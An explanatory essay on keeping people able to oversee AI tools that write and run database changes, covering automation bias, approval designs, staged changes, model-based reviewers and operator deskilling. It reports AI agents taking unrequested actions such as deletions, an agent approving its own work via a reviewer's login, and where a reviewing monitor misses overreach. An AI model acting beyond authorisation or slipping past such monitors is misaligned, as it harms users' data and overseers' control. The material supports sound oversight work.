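Besides tiring of prompts, people may trust a tool's suggestion over their own judgement, which researchers call automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected an AI's wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra effort. Rejecting an approval prompt also takes extra effort, because the operator must then find out what is wrong and ask again instead of finishing the task by clicking Yes.

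*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Most of the radiologists could have rated the images correctly by themselves. Expertise reduced the effect, but the very experienced radiologists still rated more than half of these images incorrectly. The first ten correct suggestions probably increased the radiologists' trust, as weeks of correct SQL would increase an operator's.

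Other studies found much less automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. All four had experts doing tasks from their own work. Three of the nine also fit this description, and the effect was weak in them. Many of the others used paid online workers with nothing at stake. The 13.6% from Anthropic's testers therefore may not apply directly to administrators who are responsible for a production database. But the radiologists were experts too, so expertise doesn't always prevent automation bias.

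Evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes people rely more on a tool. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, cites some experiments in which time pressure increased reliance and others in which it reduced it. Operators still need time, because nobody can count the affected rows or look up a column's type in two seconds.

Having people decide before they see the AI's recommendation is one remedy with experimental support, according to the overview in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). People can apply this to databases by writing down the expected row count before they run a change. In the region example, an owner who has written "9 customers" will have trouble accepting 46 changes.

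### What a person should approve

If attention is limited, a tool could ask for approval less often. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways to do this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each person supervised the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as permanently deleting an old timesheet or reading bank transactions.

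| Design | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model passes doubtful actions to the person | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person sets rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The model referred all seven unrequested actions to people for approval, and people approved them 46% of the time. Some may have welcomed the most frequently approved action, a call to the airport to confirm a flight, but the approval rate was still 40% without it. The people who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Reducing the number of prompts did not make people more careful with the remaining ones in this study. However, the study used a scripted day with no real accounts, and ten prompts may still be too many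 for people to consider each one carefully.

A stricter policy would require approval only for irreversible actions. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its API are irreversible, although a model classified the actions and nearly half of them were software engineering. At that rate, someone who now sees 1,000 prompts would see eight. But irreversible actions are hard to recognise in advance. A word filter would have missed the Prisma command, and whether a DROP is reversible depends on the database system. It is safer to give the tool a read-only role, under which it can read freely, and to route every write through a separate connection that always requires approval.

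In Copilot, "Always allow" covers every later statement through the same tool. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a system that instead limits each such permission to a boundary. For the shop, the boundary could be reading from the orders table.

People seem to pay more attention to a whole plan than to single steps. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. Users may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, so the difference doesn't measure how many dangers they catch. A sensible plan, such as "correct the misspelt regions", can still lead to a faulty database statement.

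A staged change avoids this problem because the person or a program judges the result before it becomes permanent. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system, called EffectMatch. In the paper's example, a business application approves changing invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". EffectMatch runs the agent's statement inside an open transaction, collects all the changes it causes and compares them with the approved one. If a trigger has also inserted a notification that nobody approved, EffectMatch rolls back both changes, even though the database reported success. It also rejects an approval that is out of date, for instance because somebody has since blocked the vendor.

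In tests on 12 business tasks, EffectMatch let all the correct changes through and rejected the wrong ones in all 39 combinations of a task and a planted fault. The researchers chose those faults themselves, so the result shows that the method works as designed but doesn't measure how many errors it would stop in a real business. As with an expected row count, somebody other than the agent has to define the expected result. For the shop, this would be "nine customers change from Nord to North, and nothing else changes".

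Many teams already review changes to a database's structure through a form of staging called migration review. The tool writes the change as a migration file, and a developer reads the file and tries it on a copy of the database. A deployment program then applies the same file to production, so the tool never needs the production password. If the file drops created_at, the reviewer can search the website's code for that column before it is deleted from production. The copy should be about as large as the original, because a change that takes a second on 100 rows may lock a table of 50 million rows for minutes.

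### A second person

It is better for someone other than the owner who asked for the region change to approve it. If the owner had forgotten that the shop has a Northwest region, they could overlook the mistake in the request, the statement and the prompt. Another person at least starts without that assumption. However, none of the experiments above tested a pair of reviewers, and two people can each rely on the other to read carefully.

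AI tools create a loophole in the rule that nobody approves their own change. If a tool writes a migration and the developer who prompted it clicks Approve, the record shows an author and a reviewer, but only one person was involved. The rule should treat whoever instructed the tool as the author. The database or the deployment program also has to enforce this rule, because an agent that can use the reviewer's login can approve its own work.

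Businesses that hold payment or financial data often have to separate these duties. PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, requires documented approval, testing and a fallback procedure for changes to the production systems it covers. It also requires separate roles for production and pre-production work, but lets organisations with few staff use other procedures that keep people accountable. In the EU, the technical rules under the Digital Operational Resilience Act require financial firms to keep the people who approve a change independent of those who request and implement it. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act is less specific. It requires the management of listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting, and auditors commonly check who can alter the databases behind the accounts. These rules apply whether a person or an AI tool wrote the SQL.

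A shop with one owner and one part-time developer can follow the same principle. The owner requests the change and checks the counts, and the developer reads the statement and runs it.

### A model as the reviewer

A model can check every statement without getting tired. When the shop's tool runs at night, a model may also be the only reviewer available. Models have outperformed people on related tasks, including the SQL repairs in Sullivan and colleagues' experiment. In the most direct comparison, Anthropic's reviewing model, auto mode, blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands that the company's testers saw (89%). Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code on most plans in August 2026.

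Auto mode uses a separate model to examine the agent's actions. This model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get a command approved. A quick check flags suspicious commands, and the model then reasons about those at greater length. If it blocks a command, the agent has to find another way or ask the user.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. A model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so other differences between the sessions may explain some of the gap.

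Planted commands that are clearly dangerous are also easier to catch than the mistakes agents make by themselves. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. In most of the missed cases, it identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised. A request to "tidy up the regions" could cause the same error, because the owner did ask for a change to the regions, but not for the Northwest to be removed.

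The reviewing model can't take into account that the Northwest has its own sales manager unless somebody has written that down. It may also miss the same errors as the model that wrote the statement, as Miyamoto and colleagues observed when a model checked its own SQL against access rules. A model from another developer might help, but it could still misread an ambiguous column name in the same way.

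A person who reviews commands alongside a model may catch few of the dangerous ones it misses. In Anthropic's test, auto mode missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those. If both had reviewed every command, together they would have caught 89.6% of the dangerous ones, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. A person adds more if they check something the model can't, such as whether nine customers is the right number.

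According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), assigning responsibility for a mistake requires tracing the action to a person who understood it and could influence it. A model's approval of a DELETE doesn't meet this condition. Neither does approval by an owner who clicks Yes on SQL they can't read, even if the log records their name as the approver.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Similarly, one engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for all his own coding but switches back to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf. For the shop, the model could review everything the tool does on a staging copy, and the owner and developer could approve the few changes meant for production. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI in drug development,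 treats human review as a control that needs its own validation. The developer could test their review by occasionally slipping a faulty change into the queue on staging to see whether anyone rejects it.

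## Does relying on AI tools erode operators' knowledge?

A developer who spots a planted error today probably learned to do so by writing SQL, getting it wrong and working out why. If an AI tool writes all the team's SQL from now on, the same developer may miss that error in three years, and a colleague who joins next year may never learn to spot it.

Deskilling covers both experts who lose a skill and newcomers who never develop it because a tool does the work. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes the two and describes the newcomers' case as more awkward because companies already hire fewer beginners.

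A business can also lose knowledge that no course teaches. Suppose the shop took over 300 of its 1,000 orders from an older system that recorded amounts without VAT. The developer who imported them remembers this, but it isn't recorded in the schema. A new programmer, even one who is excellent at SQL, would add up the amount column and get too low a total. The VAT problem comes up every few months while the developer writes the reports, but everyone may forget it once a tool writes them.

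### Bainbridge's argument about rare interventions

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic case for worrying that automation erodes operators' knowledge. She wrote about industrial plants and aircraft, where a computer controls a process and a person watches it. She argued that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the person, including taking over when the automation fails.

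Taking over from automation is harder than the routine work was, because it happens when something unusual has gone wrong. People keep a skill by using it, but automation has removed the routine work that gave operators practice. They also need to know what the process is currently doing, which someone controlling it by hand already knows. The first people to supervise an automated plant can rely on what they learned when they ran it themselves, but their successors can't. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

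Suppose the shop's developer reviews 20 generated statements a day. If one in ten is wrong, the developer has two errors a day to find. If a better tool gets only one in 1,000 wrong, an error turns up about once in ten working weeks. The shop is much better off with the second tool, but its developer gets far less practice at finding errors, and the remaining errors are probably harder to see.

Grigorev's deletion of his course platform fits the part of the argument about operators losing an up-to-date picture of the system. He still knew how Terraform works, but he had lost track of what the agent had done.

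Research on pilots gives some support to the claim about skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI and human expertise, reports that cockpit automation leaves manual flying skills largely intact but does more damage to pilots' awareness of the situation, diagnosis of failures and decisions about what to do next. If databases are similar, an administrator who has used a tool for years might still remember the syntax of a join but be slower to work out why a total is wrong.

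Bainbridge doesn't say how fast skills decline. She also assumes that a person will sometimes have to take over. People who expect the tools to become reliable enough to work without this would dispute that assumption.

### Learning a new library with an assistant

The experiment closest to database work, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None of them had used Trio before. Everyone had instructions and web search, and a random half also had a chat assistant built on GPT-4o that could see their code and write a complete solution. All the programmers had up to 35 minutes for the tasks, then took a quiz about the library without AI.

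Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the study, reports average scores of 50% with the assistant and 67% without it (p = 0.01). The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, about 15 percentage points rather than 17, but this hardly changes the result. The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. However, four people without the assistant ran out of time on the second task, and nobody with it did.

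The gap was widest on the debugging questions, which test the skill an operator needs to find a fault in generated SQL. People without the assistant ran into a median of three errors, compared with one for those who had it. Shen and Tamkin think fixing these errors taught the first group how the library works. They hadn't planned to compare types of question, so that comparison is weaker evidence than the overall gap.

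The gap appeared at every level of experience. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but 29 of the 52 had coded for at least seven years. Experienced people become beginners again with an unfamiliar tool, as a PostgreSQL administrator would at a company that runs Oracle.

Scores also differed widely with how people used the assistant:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
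|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions and ended by having it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it check and fix their code again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

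The two people with the highest average quiz score let the assistant write their code, as the four fastest people did. They then spent a few more minutes asking about it. The groups are too small to show that the questions made the difference, and people chose their own approach, so someone curious enough to ask might have done well on the quiz anyway.

The session lasted about an hour. Participants earned a flat fee, were told to finish as fast as they could, and had no further use for Trio. At work, they might have gone back to learn what they had skipped. On the other hand, current coding agents write and run code with much less user involvement than a chat window requires. Shen and Tamkin didn't test an agent, but they expect agents to reduce learning further.

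### Giving up sooner

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, asked whether people also try less hard once an assistant is gone. They ran three randomised online experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, one group worked on 12 fraction problems with a GPT-5 assistant that already had the answers, so typing "answer?" was enough to get them. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone. The group that had used the assistant solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, compared with 74% and 11% for the group that had worked alone throughout.

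Liu and colleagues point out a flaw in this comparison. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass that test with the assistant's help. They therefore excluded 43 people from the unassisted group and only six from the assisted group.

Their second experiment fixed this by testing people before the assistant appeared. With 585 people, the gap shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%, p = 0.02), and the difference in skipped problems, 10% against 7%, could easily be due to chance. In the third experiment, which used reading comprehension, the gaps were larger again. People who had used the assistant answered 76% of the final questions correctly and skipped 8%, compared with 89% and 1% for the others.

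In the second experiment, 61% of the people who had the assistant said they had mainly asked it for answers. When they later worked alone, they solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the group without AI. As in Shen and Tamkin's study, people chose how to use the assistant.

Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget fractions. The participants who had the assistant had missed some practice and perhaps got used to quick answers, so the experiments are weak evidence about an expert with ten years of SQL experience. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately afterwards and don't know whether the effect lasts until the next day. Participants' pay also didn't depend on correct answers, so they had no reason to persist. An operator usually has a reason, but checking a total that looks fine takes the same kind of patience.

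*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) used logic puzzles in which people put six objects in order according to five rules. The 124 participants worked alone for about eight minutes, with or without help for 20 minutes, then alone again. Help revealed the position of one object in exchange for a small or slightly larger deduction from the participant's points.

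All three groups got faster with practice from the first phase to the last. People who never had access to help improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects a minute, those with expensive help by 1.66, and those with cheap help by 1.32. This order is consistent with help replacing practice, but the evidence is weak, since even the largest difference passes only a lenient one-sided test (p < 0.10). In the last phase, all three groups were equally accurate, but the cheap-help group was slower.

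The study is more useful as a warning against judging a person's skill from assisted work. When Wu and colleagues used performance in the middle phase to predict performance in the last, they overestimated the people who had asked for help and underestimated the others. A manager who sees a new analyst deliver correct reports with an AI tool could overestimate the analyst's skill in the same way.

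### Cases where people learned more

Some experiments suggest that AI tools can improve people's knowledge. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a 211-person trial by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised scores on a supervised test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. It was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain things. Those who had it write text for them lost their gains when they no longer had access to it.

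Fan also describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school students. An ordinary GPT-4 tutor raised marks on practice problems by 48% but lowered marks on a later exam taken without AI by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice marks even more, and the students who used it did about as well in the exam as those who had practised without AI. The researchers assigned the versions, so the students' own choices can't explain the difference.

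Evidence from working professionals is mixed too. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, summarises a three-month experiment in which patent lawyers drafted with AI and then did a task without it. Senior lawyers who had used AI did better on that task than those who hadn't. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average than other juniors, but more of them did either well or badly. At one call centre, workers who had used an AI assistant still handled chats faster when it was down than they had before they got it, so they seem to have learned some of what it suggested.

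The senior lawyers provide the most direct evidence here against the claim that experts lose skill within months. But three months is short compared with a career, and a lawyer who edits a draft still reads every sentence of it. Operators often don't read generated SQL that closely, and some aren't able to.

### Several years of practice records

Hour-long experiments can't measure effects that develop over years. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, an open site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. He couldn't see who used AI, so he looked for a pattern that AI use would probably produce: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem, and fewer quick retries to fix an error.

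Among users not listed as entrants in two elite contests that ban AI, those with a stronger pattern improved more slowly after ChatGPT's release. A one-standard-deviation increase in the pattern was associated with gaining about 18 fewer rating points, roughly 6% of the average gain. Among listed entrants, the association was smaller and not significant. Among people who had started in the AI era and reached one of the contests, the university-level ICPC, a larger shift towards the pattern was associated with higher team scores, although the evidence is borderline (p = 0.055).

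Yao thinks the same traces can come from people who have AI solve the problem for them and from people who solve it themselves and use AI to explain or check. The contests' qualifying rounds ban AI, so they mostly let through the second group. This is plausible, but a programmer who becomes more careful would also need fewer attempts. The shift also doesn't line up neatly with the release of GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT, which makes it harder to be sure that AI caused it.

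Zhang, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in Coding Behavior and Performance Since the Introduction of LLMs*, studied ten semesters of a cloud-computing course at Carnegie Mellon University. One assignment, which 721 students attempted, stayed the same throughout. After ChatGPT appeared, students changed far more lines between submissions and handed in longer programs, which is consistent with a model rewriting code that students had not asked it to change. There was no sign of a problem in the marks, since nearly everyone had a perfect score on the assignment before and after, and team project scores rose.

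Zhang and colleagues suspect that some students learned less, and they found the changes in behaviour correlate with weaker overall performance. But they didn't observe AI use, which the course's rules forbade for individual work, and they had no test that isolated what students could do unaided. The course's MySQL queries would have been closer to an operator's work, but the researchers left them out because the right answers look too much alike to reveal how a student produced them.

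### Doctors working without their AI

The best-known field evidence about experts comes from colonoscopy, where an AI system can mark possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. Margondai and colleagues report that Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied procedures that experienced doctors performed without AI. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their clinics began to use AI routinely in other procedures.

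Other doctors soon published objections. The patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. The study covered only 19 doctors and didn't report how long they spent looking. Two related measures, the number of adenomas per procedure and the detection of advanced growths, showed no significant decline, which would be odd if the doctors had become worse at spotting growths.

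In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors between 2021 and 2025, before they used AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. The researchers recorded how often a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres across 5,013 colonoscopies.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
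|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's results differed significantly between the first period and the last.

This doesn't rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows a fall from 28% to roughly 23%, nearly as large as the one Budzyń and colleagues found. The less experienced doctors entered the last period about two years after their first procedure in the study, so ordinary learning may have hidden some decline. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer procedures in that period. Every doctor also went through the periods in the same order, not a randomly assigned one.

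The two studies also tested doctors under different conditions. Budzyń and colleagues looked at unaided procedures by doctors who were still using AI the rest of the time, while Pedersen and colleagues studied doctors after the AI was gone. Both results could be right if doctors look less carefully while they are accustomed to AI help and recover after it is removed. An operator who writes one SQL statement by hand in a week and has AI generate the rest is in the same situation as the doctors Budzyń and colleagues studied.

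The colonoscopy figures don't apply directly to databases. A doctor has one chance, lasting seconds, to notice a shape in a moving picture, while an operator reading a DELETE can stop, count the rows and ask a colleague. Operators' errors come more often from not knowing something, such as that an order can have two shipments, than from failing to notice it in time. But the colonoscopy figures may understate the risk in one respect, because the doctor still moves the instrument and searches the whole bowel with AI switched on, whereas an operator whose tool writes the SQL may do almost none of the original work.

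### Why usage data can't show the loss

None of these researchers followed database administrators or analysts over time, so their results don't show how quickly operators lose SQL skills or fail to develop them. Toolmakers have records of millions of conversations, but Fan explains why more such records wouldn't answer the question.

Fan uses K₀ for what a person can do without the tool at the start and K₁ for what the same person can do without it after a period of use. The change in skill is:

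> ΔK = K₁ − K₀

Usage records contain the task, the conversation and the immediate result, but neither quantity, and a good result can go with a rise or a fall in ΔK. Suppose two analysts at the shop each have a tool produce 200 correct reports in a year. The database's log would look the same for both, even if one had read and questioned the SQL and would now recognise the NOT IN mistake, while the other had copied 200 numbers into a spreadsheet.

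Usage data mostly cover skilled people applying an existing stock of knowledge, while experiments mostly cover students and novices whose knowledge is still forming. Fan calls this the stock–formation gap. The experiments measure changes in knowledge (ΔK) but rarely include more than about a thousand people. Fan concludes that the evidence doesn't support a claim about whole populations in either direction.

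Records can show a loss of knowledge if they include a test that people take without the tool. Fan cites a learning platform with 3.2 million recorded interactions. Once ChatGPT was available, students there spent less time on problems that AI could solve. Their scores rose on unsupervised tests but fell on supervised tests of what they had retained. A company that looked only at the unsupervised scores would have concluded that its training had improved.

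### Forgetting one's own data

Hardly any of this research deals with what staff know about their own schema. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), a set of interviews with junior software developers, comes closest. In 12 of 13 accounts, the developers no longer asked senior colleagues about implementation or syntax, because AI answered those questions. They still asked about the project's conventions, business rules and architecture.

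This is partly reassuring, because the VAT on the imported orders is a business rule, and the developers evidently know they can't get such rules from a model. But people often pass on this kind of knowledge by accident. For example, a junior analyst asks a developer how to write a join, and the developer looks at the screen and says, "Watch out, those older amounts don't include VAT." If the analyst asks an AI tool instead, they don't hear the warning. The interviews don't show how often this happens, and it would be hard to measure.

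An AI tool could also preserve this knowledge. It can read every column comment in seconds, and if the developer writes down the rule about VAT, the tool can apply it to every request, even after the developer leaves. The knowledge is lost when staff forget a rule that nobody has written down, and a shop that relied on one developer's memory was already taking that risk before it used AI.

### When losing a skill does no harm

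Many skills disappear without anyone missing them. Before relational databases, a programmer often had to know how records were stored and follow links from one to the next. In 1970, Edgar Codd, who devised the relational model at IBM, argued that users should be protected from having to know how a machine organises their data. SQL put this into practice. A query such as `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders;` describes the result, and the database determines how to find it. Most people who write SQL today couldn't locate an order on a disk, and this doesn't make their reports any worse.

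Compilers had a similar effect, and few programmers now read the processor instructions that compilers produce from source code. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' skills in arithmetic and problem solving. From this point of view, text-to-SQL is the next tool of this kind. An operator who no longer has to remember the order of SQL clauses can spend the time finding out what the business needs, and an owner who never knew SQL loses nothing. If models also become better than people at checking SQL, as some already are at blocking dangerous commands, training people to check it would be as unnecessary as training them to check a compiler's output.

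The comparison with a compiler is a good test because programmers have strong reasons to trust compilers. A compiler's input is a program in a language with exact rules, which determine whether the output is correct. The same compiler with the same settings gives a program the same meaning every time. Compilers have bugs, but thousands of people use each one, so someone usually finds the serious bugs, and a single repair fixes each bug for everyone.

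Generated SQL has few of these properties. The answer to "How many orders do we have?" could be 1,000 or 988, depending on what counts as an order, and no rule of English determines which. A model can give different answers on different days. If it picks the wrong one for this shop, the tool's other customers won't discover the mistake, because they don't have the shop's data.

Better models will remove some but not all of these problems. Models already wrote some of the queries in Sullivan and colleagues' experiment correctly every time, so reading every such query may soon be a waste of time. But one of GPT-5.5's repairs apparently failed because the model interpreted the description differently, and more skill in SQL wouldn't have helped it determine which interpretation the business wanted. An operator can write a more exact request, like the one for September's sales, but that takes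 much of the knowledge that the tool was supposed to make unnecessary.

SQL didn't make it useless to know how a database runs a query. Somebody still has to understand this when NOT IN takes minutes and NOT EXISTS takes milliseconds. Far fewer people need this knowledge than in 1970, and most businesses can hire or ask someone who has it. The same could happen with writing SQL. A business doesn't need every employee to recognise a join that counts orders twice, but it needs access to somebody who can.

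Some SQL skills are safer to lose than others. If an operator forgets whether a database uses LIMIT or TOP and writes the wrong one, the database rejects the statement and a tool can correct it. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz because a quick search fixes that kind of mistake. But the database accepts a query that counts an order twice or mixes amounts with and without VAT, and the wrong total reaches the accounts unless somebody knows enough to doubt it.

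An operator can make part of the work resemble compiled code by reusing tested queries. For example, a developer can check the query for the monthly sales report once, try it on test data and store it as a view. The tool then runs the same query every month instead of writing a new one, and nobody has to inspect it again until the tables change.

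## How can an organisation keep people able to oversee these tools?

A stored view reduces checking only if someone can judge its query when the view is created and again when the tables change. To keep staff able to do this, an organisation can change how they use AI tools, have them practise without the tools, and test what they can still do. Classroom experiments give some evidence about the first measure. The case for the other two is based mostly on incidents and on experience in aviation, because none of the studies above tried them on database teams.

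### Attempts before answers, and hints

The simplest rule is for people to write their own query before asking the tool for one. Suppose the shop's analyst needs the number of orders in each region. They write the SQL and a rough guess at the result before the tool writes its version. If the two queries return different numbers, the analyst has to find out why, which gives them practice they would lose by routinely relying on the tool. Matching numbers can still be wrong, since both queries may include the test customers.

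None of the experiments above assigned people to attempt a query first, so the rule has no direct support in database work. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, people who wrote the code themselves did fairly well on the later quiz, but they had chosen to work that way. Software could at least require an attempt first. *How Adding Metacognitive Requirements in Support of AI Feedback in Practice Exams* (2025) describes a biology course in which 1,002 students took practice exams. They had to choose an answer, rate their confidence and explain their choice before they saw any AI feedback. A database tool could likewise hide its query until the analyst has typed some SQL.

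Giving hints instead of answers has better evidence behind it, including the school trial in which a hint-giving tutor avoided the harm done by an ordinary one. For SQL, the closest comparison is an early one by Kumar, Reza and colleagues (2024), *Understanding Help-Seeking Behavior of Students Using LLMs vs. Web Search*. In a university database course, 39 students each solved two SQL problems, using a different source of help for each: web search, plain ChatGPT on GPT-3.5, or a GPT-3.5 chatbot given a description of the course and instructed not to give exact answers.

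Students sent more than twice as many messages to the course chatbot, which withheld the answer, as they sent to ChatGPT or a search engine. The quality of their final queries didn't differ significantly (p = 0.14), and neither did the mental effort they reported. The study can't show whether students learned more with the course chatbot, because Kumar and colleagues never tested them without help.

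*Beyond Access* (Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues, 2026) reports such tests from a four-week summer course on probability and statistics at the University of Tehran. After the first week, the researchers divided 50 students into three groups with similar early scores. One group practised without AI, one used a GPT-4o-mini chatbot freely, and one used the same chatbot after training in how to learn from it. The training told students to ask for reasoning and single steps rather than solutions, and to check the chatbot's answers. Everyone took the quizzes without help, and sat the final exam two weeks after the last quiz. The analysis covers the 37 students who completed enough of the course.

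| Average score out of 100 | No AI | Free use | Guided use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth practice assignment (AI allowed in two groups) | 52 | 66 | 52 |
| Fourth quiz, without AI | 50 | 57 | 73 |
| Final exam, without AI | 56 | 56 | 70 |

The free users did best on the fourth assignment, when they had the chatbot, but not on the quiz that followed. A manager who looked only at assisted work would have wrongly expected them to do best on the quiz too.

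Amanlou and colleagues stress that these results are exploratory. On the fourth quiz, guided users scored 23 points more than the group without AI, with a margin of error from 5 to 39 points. Their 16-point lead over the free users could be due to chance, as could their leads over both groups on the final exam. The researchers didn't assign the groups at random, and for the outcome analysis they regrouped four students by how they had actually used the chatbot. With about a dozen students in each group, moving four could noticeably change the averages. Students who ask for reasoning might also have done well anyway.

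Training only partly changed students' habits. In the groups as first assigned, guided students followed an average of 3.2 of the six rules for good use, compared with 2.4 for free users, who had not been taught the rules. Few students in either group used the chatbot to quiz themselves. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026), a randomised trial in a programming course, also found that brief instruction improved how students prompt for learning.

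An organisation can easily try hints by adding a line to the tool's instructions for junior staff, such as "Explain the next step and wait for my attempt before you show any SQL." Staff should be able to switch this off when they need a quick fix, such as when the shop's website is down.

### What aviation regulators did

Pilots have faced the same problem for decades. *Manual Flight Operations*, an advisory from the Americas safety group RASG-PA, reports that pilots at three large airlines flew by hand for an average of less than five minutes per flight. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recommended that crews switch off the autopilot more often when their workload is low, according to the business aviation association NBAA (2013).

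The FAA then made manual flying part of required training. Its *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) lists the additions to airlines' approved programmes, including recovering from a stall and flying without a reliable airspeed reading. The FAA also asks airlines to assess manual flying and to encourage it on ordinary flights, sometimes for a whole departure or arrival. The captain decides when conditions are suitable. The FAA advises against quotas such as ten hours a month unless scientific evidence supports them.

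The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, is more cautious. Its non-binding bulletin *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) says automation has made flying safer overall and advises airlines to assess carefully when pilots may practise manual flying with passengers on board. It also recommends using recorded flight data to check whether manual flying makes flights less precise, and adjusting the policy accordingly. Neither document reports whether pilots' skills have improved as a result.

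Database teams can copy airline training's emphasis on practising failures. A pilot with an unreliable airspeed reading and a person checking a wrong sales total both have to notice that a normal-looking number can't be right. ACT ARC, a committee that advises the FAA on airline training, cites a NASA study which found that cognitive skills such as recognising failures fade quickly without practice. Practice time is therefore better used on recognising failures than on syntax.

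Operators can also work regularly without AI, just as pilots fly by hand when the captain judges it appropriate. The analyst could write one ordinary report by hand on a quiet day, but not an hour before the accounts are due. Operators can practise more safely than pilots, since a staging copy behaves much like production and nobody gets hurt if they make a mistake on it.

Airlines need a regulator's approval for their training programmes, but no equivalent authority checks whether a shop's developer can still read a join. There is also no figure from aviation for how much practice an operator needs, and the FAA's warning about quotas applies to any monthly practice schedule for a database team.

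### Restore drills and planted errors

In a restore drill, somebody recovers the database from a backup while nothing is wrong. The shop could practise for a tool deleting all the orders at 3.15 p.m. The person gets an empty server and the written instructions, but no help from the colleague who usually does this. They restore the database to its state at 3.14 p.m. and compare the number of orders and the time of the newest one with figures noted beforehand. A colleague records how long the restore took and how many orders are missing.

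Grigorev's automatic nightly restore shows that his backup works, but not that anyone else could use it. At GitLab, backups had been failing unnoticed, and a drill would probably have revealed this before the team needed the backups. The evidence for drills comes from incidents like these, not from a comparison of teams with and without drills. The person doing the drill should use a login that can't write to production, so that running a command on the wrong server, as someone did at GitLab, does no harm.

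A planted-error exercise tests review in a similar way. Somebody mixes faulty statements with correct ones in a review queue on staging and records which statements the reviewers reject. The faults can come from the team's history, such as a join that counts an order twice. The queue needs correct statements too, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every fault.

Anthropic's test with dangerous commands shows that planted errors can be used to measure the quality of review, but not that repeated practice with them improves it. *The Pedagogy of AI Mistakes* (2026) comes closest to testing whether such practice helps. Students in a database course had to find the mistakes in AI-generated work and revise it using what they had learned about databases. The paper reports gains over the course, though these could have come from the rest of the teaching. It found no significant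 correlation between the gains and how much students thought they knew about databases at the start (r = −0.09, p = 0.77), but these figures imply a sample of only about a dozen students, too few to detect any but a very strong relationship.

Planted errors probably make reviewers seem better than they are, because people who expect errors look harder for them. Spreading them over the month would reduce this effect. The results are still useful for comparing one half-year with the next, provided the errors are about equally hard to find.

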